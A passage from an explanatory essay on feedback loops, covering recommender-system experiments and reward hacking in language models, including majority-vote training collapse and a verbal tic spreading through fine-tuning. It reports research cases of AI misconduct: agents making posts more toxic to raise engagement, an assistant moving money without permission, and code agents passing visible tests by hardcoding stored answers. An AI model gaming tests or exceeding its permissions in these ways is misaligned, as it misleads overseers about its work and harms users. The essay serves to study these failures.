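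If so, the system raised engagement by predicting better, and the feedback loop involved no manipulation of users. But the formal model behind this interpretation assumes that users' tastes are fixed, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may have strengthened users' general attachment to the platform. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks but the effect on late-night use did not, which a new habit of staying up late could also explain.

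Evidence from India also favours the view that users' tastes are fixed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with a platform similar to TikTok, which replaced personalised ranking with random posts for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept the usual feed for 6 million others. Over a month, users given random posts spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. Users who had previously seen very few toxic posts saw about 13 in the month instead of 10, but did not share more. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

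In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result using an imitation of YouTube. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose, largely by changing which videos were on offer, but barely moved their views on gun control or the minimum wage. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is too short to reveal a slow drift in their views.

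Kalra's null result has a different weakness. The experiment took a recommender away from people who had been using it. If the recommender had already shaped their tastes, a month without it might not reverse the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both removing and introducing an algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to use the assigned feed for seven weeks in 2023.

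Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, and raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on these views or follows. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to, and so still see those accounts' posts in the chronological feed. However, people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. For most participants, the researchers also had only self-reports that they had stayed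 on the assigned feed.

Despite those limits, the X experiment is good evidence that a live recommender can change people's opinions, but it is not evidence that the algorithm exploits the change. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes on average (13,212 compared with 2,781) and were somewhat more often conservative, so the change in opinion could be a side effect of promoting popular posts. To demonstrate exploitation, researchers would have to show that people with changed opinions were easier to engage or predict, and that training had favoured recommendations for that reason. An operator could test for this by training recommenders with and without an outer loop, giving them to separate groups of users, and comparing how much each group's opinions changed.

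## Language models that learn from or react to their own output

While people are using a language model, something it wrote earlier can come back as input, for example when it rereads its old posts. This doesn't change its weights, the numbers set by training. During training, the model's answers can determine its reward or become examples for it to copy, and then its weights change.

### Rereading old posts to raise engagement

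*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) described how feedback loops can cause harm while a model is in use. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its co-authors, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" eight years earlier. The paper uses "in-context reward hacking" to mean that a deployed model optimises an objective, perhaps one only implied by its instructions, and creates harmful side effects in the process. The models tested are long out of date, but the two mechanisms the paper identified don't depend on a particular model.

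In *output refinement*, the model keeps improving a piece of text. One example is an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter. It posts something and people respond. In the next round, it retrieves its earlier posts into its context window (the text it can read at one time) and uses them as a starting point for a more controversial version. This increases both engagement and toxicity. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so small changes can add up.

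In *policy refinement*, the model changes its course of action. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that works around an error from a service it is trying to use. It completes more of its users' tasks, but violates safety constraints to do so. For instance, an assistant that can't pay a bill because an account is empty might move money from another account without asking.

Pan and colleagues tested both kinds of refinement in simulated, text-based environments, where a model received a task, acted and saw the results. Both increased with more rounds of feedback, and in the Twitter case engagement and toxicity rose together. Larger models did not solve the problem, and better instructions were not a reliable fix because people forget to state safety constraints and models don't always follow the ones they get.

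A test that uses each question only once can't detect an effect that takes several rounds to appear. Pan and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to run more feedback cycles, simulate several kinds of loop, and insert observations that a model would rarely encounter in an ordinary test.

The Twitter agent is hacking its objective, but it doesn't need a feedback loop in the 2016 sense, where part of the objective reinforces itself. Even if followers' tastes never changed and the platform showed every post to the same number of people, so that yesterday's popularity didn't help today's post, the agent could still raise engagement every round by learning from the responses and rewriting. If it stopped rewriting, toxicity would stop rising, whereas the advertising loop continues even when the display rule stays the same. The harm here therefore comes from repeated optimisation, though a platform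 that promotes already popular accounts would add a self-reinforcing component.

### Code agents and held-out tests

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer and better measured case, agents that improve computer programs over many rounds. At each step, the agent proposes changes to a program, runs a public test and uses the score to choose which version to develop further. The researchers also kept a private test, closer to real use, that the agent never saw.

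One set of tasks consisted of 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score was a kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score was the speed of a whole training run that used it. The other set had ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, with a few public test cases and a larger private collection. Zhao and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps on each task. They counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not, which was true of 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the others.

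On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share that improved in public and the share that improved in private grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues described, in which more rounds do more harm. But the measure can count legitimate improvements as hacks. For example, an agent may double the speed of a kernel that takes up a tiny part of a training run, and the whole run may get no faster. Some of the growth may also come from tasks on which the agent had found no public improvement by step 10, and so had nothing that could count as a hack.

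Zhao and colleagues also had the models review their own histories for signs of hacking. When a review followed every new best score, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. With the same reviews, the rate on the other problems rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. Random reviews helped on kernels when they occurred at 15% of steps but not at 10% or 20%, which suggests that the benefit is fragile.

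A case in their later *SpecBench*, a collection of 30 large programming tasks, is harder to interpret as innocent. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. At one point in the search, it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and more often agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination.

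However, a long loop of self-improvement that selects by score doesn't always make hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the process repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and kept versions according to a numeric grade. On 38 kernel engineering cases that played no part in the grade, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The numbers are small, since this is a drop from about 21 cases to 12, and the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

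These code agents can hack their reward without a self-reinforcing objective. The visible tests give the same program the same score in round 100 as in round 1. Additional rounds only give the search more chances to find a program that exploits the tests.

### When the most common answer earns the reward

In the training loop, by contrast, the measure itself can change as the model changes. Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match a known solution. When they have no solutions, they can use majority-vote reward, a form of self-judged reward. They ask the model the same question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward every attempt that gives that answer.

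Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Forty attempts agree on the same wrong answer, 35 are right, and 25 are scattered among other mistakes. The 40 wrong attempts earn the reward, so training makes that answer more likely, and it wins the next vote by more. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the process. If the winning answer has probability *p*, then training fully on one round's votes would raise it to

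*p*′ = *pe*^(1/*β*) / (*pe*^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*),

where *β* is the strength of a penalty for departing from the current model. In other words, the odds of the winning answer are *e*^(1/*β*) times what they were. Real training goes only part of the way in each round. The table assumes, for illustration, that each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 and that the other answers shrink in proportion.

| Round | Wrong majority answer (also the average reward) | Right answer | Scattered answers |
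|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 84% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 1% |

The reward climbs towards its maximum while accuracy falls towards zero. If the 40 attempts had been right and the 35 wrong, the same procedure would have driven accuracy towards 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct. He et al. prove a similar result, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely.

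The first assumption is unreliable when two answers are close and the model gives only a few attempts. In a group of eight attempts from the model above, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one about 36% of the time, and training would then favor the right answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this competition between answers on multiple-choice questions with three models. Random variation in the first few groups often determined which of two close answers won. In the sets that the researchers kept training, none of the 1,792 questions on which an answer had reached 95% later switched to a different leading answer. An early lead gained by chance can therefore last, as it can for an advertisement when feedback is strong enough.

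This case fits the 2016 definition better than any of the loops that arise during use. The votes are meant to represent correctness, but they also determine the reward, which in turn determines the next votes. It is also a purer case of reward hacking than the advertising loop, because it raises the score that training is meant to raise, whereas the advertising loop made its system worse at collecting clicks.

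### Where accuracy rose and where it collapsed

Majority-vote reward has worked surprisingly well on hard questions, although the illustration suggests it would be useless there. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the solutions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Trained models could also score higher than the original model did by majority vote, which a model that had only learned to give its original majority answers could not do.

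*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for how training on majority answers can favour correct answers even when the majority is wrong. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies the total to weights that all the questions share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If the changes from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. A hundred changes of equal size add up to a hundred times the size of one if they all point the same way, but only about ten times if their directions are random. In one batch, the combined update favoured correct answers on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

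Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting correct labels. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a rule common to all the questions. On this account, whether the errors share a pattern matters much more than how many there are. They expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, for example, or when training returns to the same questions until the errors build up. Even in their own experiments, training on correct labels gave better final results.

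Long training on large question sets has repeatedly gone wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training with majority-vote reward at first worked about as well as training with correct labels. On a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

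*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that earned full reward for wrong answers because all its attempts agreed. After 846 steps, it answered "0" to a question about dissolving sugar and to another about a spinning wheel, even though its working contained the correct answers (68.4 grams for the sugar question).

This goes beyond what the illustration predicts, which is that the model becomes stuck on an answer it already preferred. That can happen without the model discovering anything. A model that answers "0" to unrelated questions has learned a general method of winning votes, because that method earned reward in training, and so it exploits the feedback loop. Giving the same answer to every question is also an extreme case of the shared error that Wilson and colleagues warn about.

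Rewarding a model for confidence instead of agreement tends to fail in other ways. He et al. compared majority vote with four confidence rewards. When they rewarded the probability of the whole response, the model wrote very short responses, since every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low uncertainty averaged over the response, the model padded its text with repetition. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), collapse under confidence rewards in mathematics also damaged performance on programming and general knowledge. Collapse under majority vote did little damage in those areas, probably because it mostly corrupted the final answer and left the reasoning intact.

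### What prevented collapse

He and colleagues tuned the training settings for all five rewards, but nearly every version still declined eventually. Their most stable setup lasted about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems made more difference. With the same number of training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. In an extreme test, they trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all the majority votes were wrong. The model became confidently wrong on those problems, as in the illustration, but improved on two separate mathematics tests.

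Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small sets are safer because the model soon answers each question consistently, so all its attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large set keeps supplying new questions, and giving them all the same answer becomes an easy way to be consistent. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also traces collapse to what questions have in common. In one setup, removing a shared direction in the updates prevented collapse, and restoring that direction brought it back. In a full network, however, correcting the imbalance between answers only moved the instability elsewhere. The shared weights that let errors cancel can therefore also spread a bad pattern of answers from one question to others.

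Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with correct labels for just 1% of the problems.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. They could select these without labels, by how strongly the model agreed with itself.
- They took all the votes from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training much more stable with similar accuracy.

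Fixing the votes is close to the reward pretraining that the 2016 paper proposed. It removes the feedback, so a model that answers "0" to everything now earns a reward only where the original model's majority answer was "0". But the votes can still be wrong. In the illustration, the fixed label is the wrong answer with 40 votes, and training can still drive accuracy on that question to zero.

An outside check can correct these feedback loops. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular false answer that gains votes with each round, and uses a software tool to check answers so that the false one can be outvoted. He et al. used a model's checks of its own work as the reward on a puzzle in which it must combine numbers to reach a target. The reward became less accurate at around 200 steps, as the model began to exploit the checker, and then recovered,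 while the model kept getting better at the puzzle.

He and colleagues class self-checking as an external reward, which is debatable because the model still gives the verdict. But checking a sum is much easier than finding one, and the verdict doesn't depend on how popular an answer is. Their result suggests that a model can judge its own output without a runaway loop if it bases its judgement on something it can verify. The result is less reassuring for essays or advice, where checking may be no easier than writing.

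### Goblins in the training data

A model's output can feed back into its training even when developers don't reward agreement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A later investigation found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

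The reward OpenAI had used to train this personality favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The habit also spread beyond the personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in responses written with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make the verbal tic more common. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate text, and the tic becomes more common still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. That model used such words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had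 the Nerdy personality.

That is good evidence that the loop existed, but it doesn't establish how much the loop contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the original reward may have affected it directly. The reward for playfulness was also an ordinary flawed proxy, and it didn't grow with the number of goblins. Only the fine-tuning fits the 2016 definition, because its objective is to match a set of examples that the model helped to write, and those examples reflect its habits. Nothing in that stage specifically rewards goblins, so the loop reinforces the habit without the model trying to exploit it, much like the advertising system.

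OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filter matters most for breaking the feedback loop, because training on examples that already mentioned goblins would have kept reinforcing the habit after the reward was gone. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these fixes, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the creature words.
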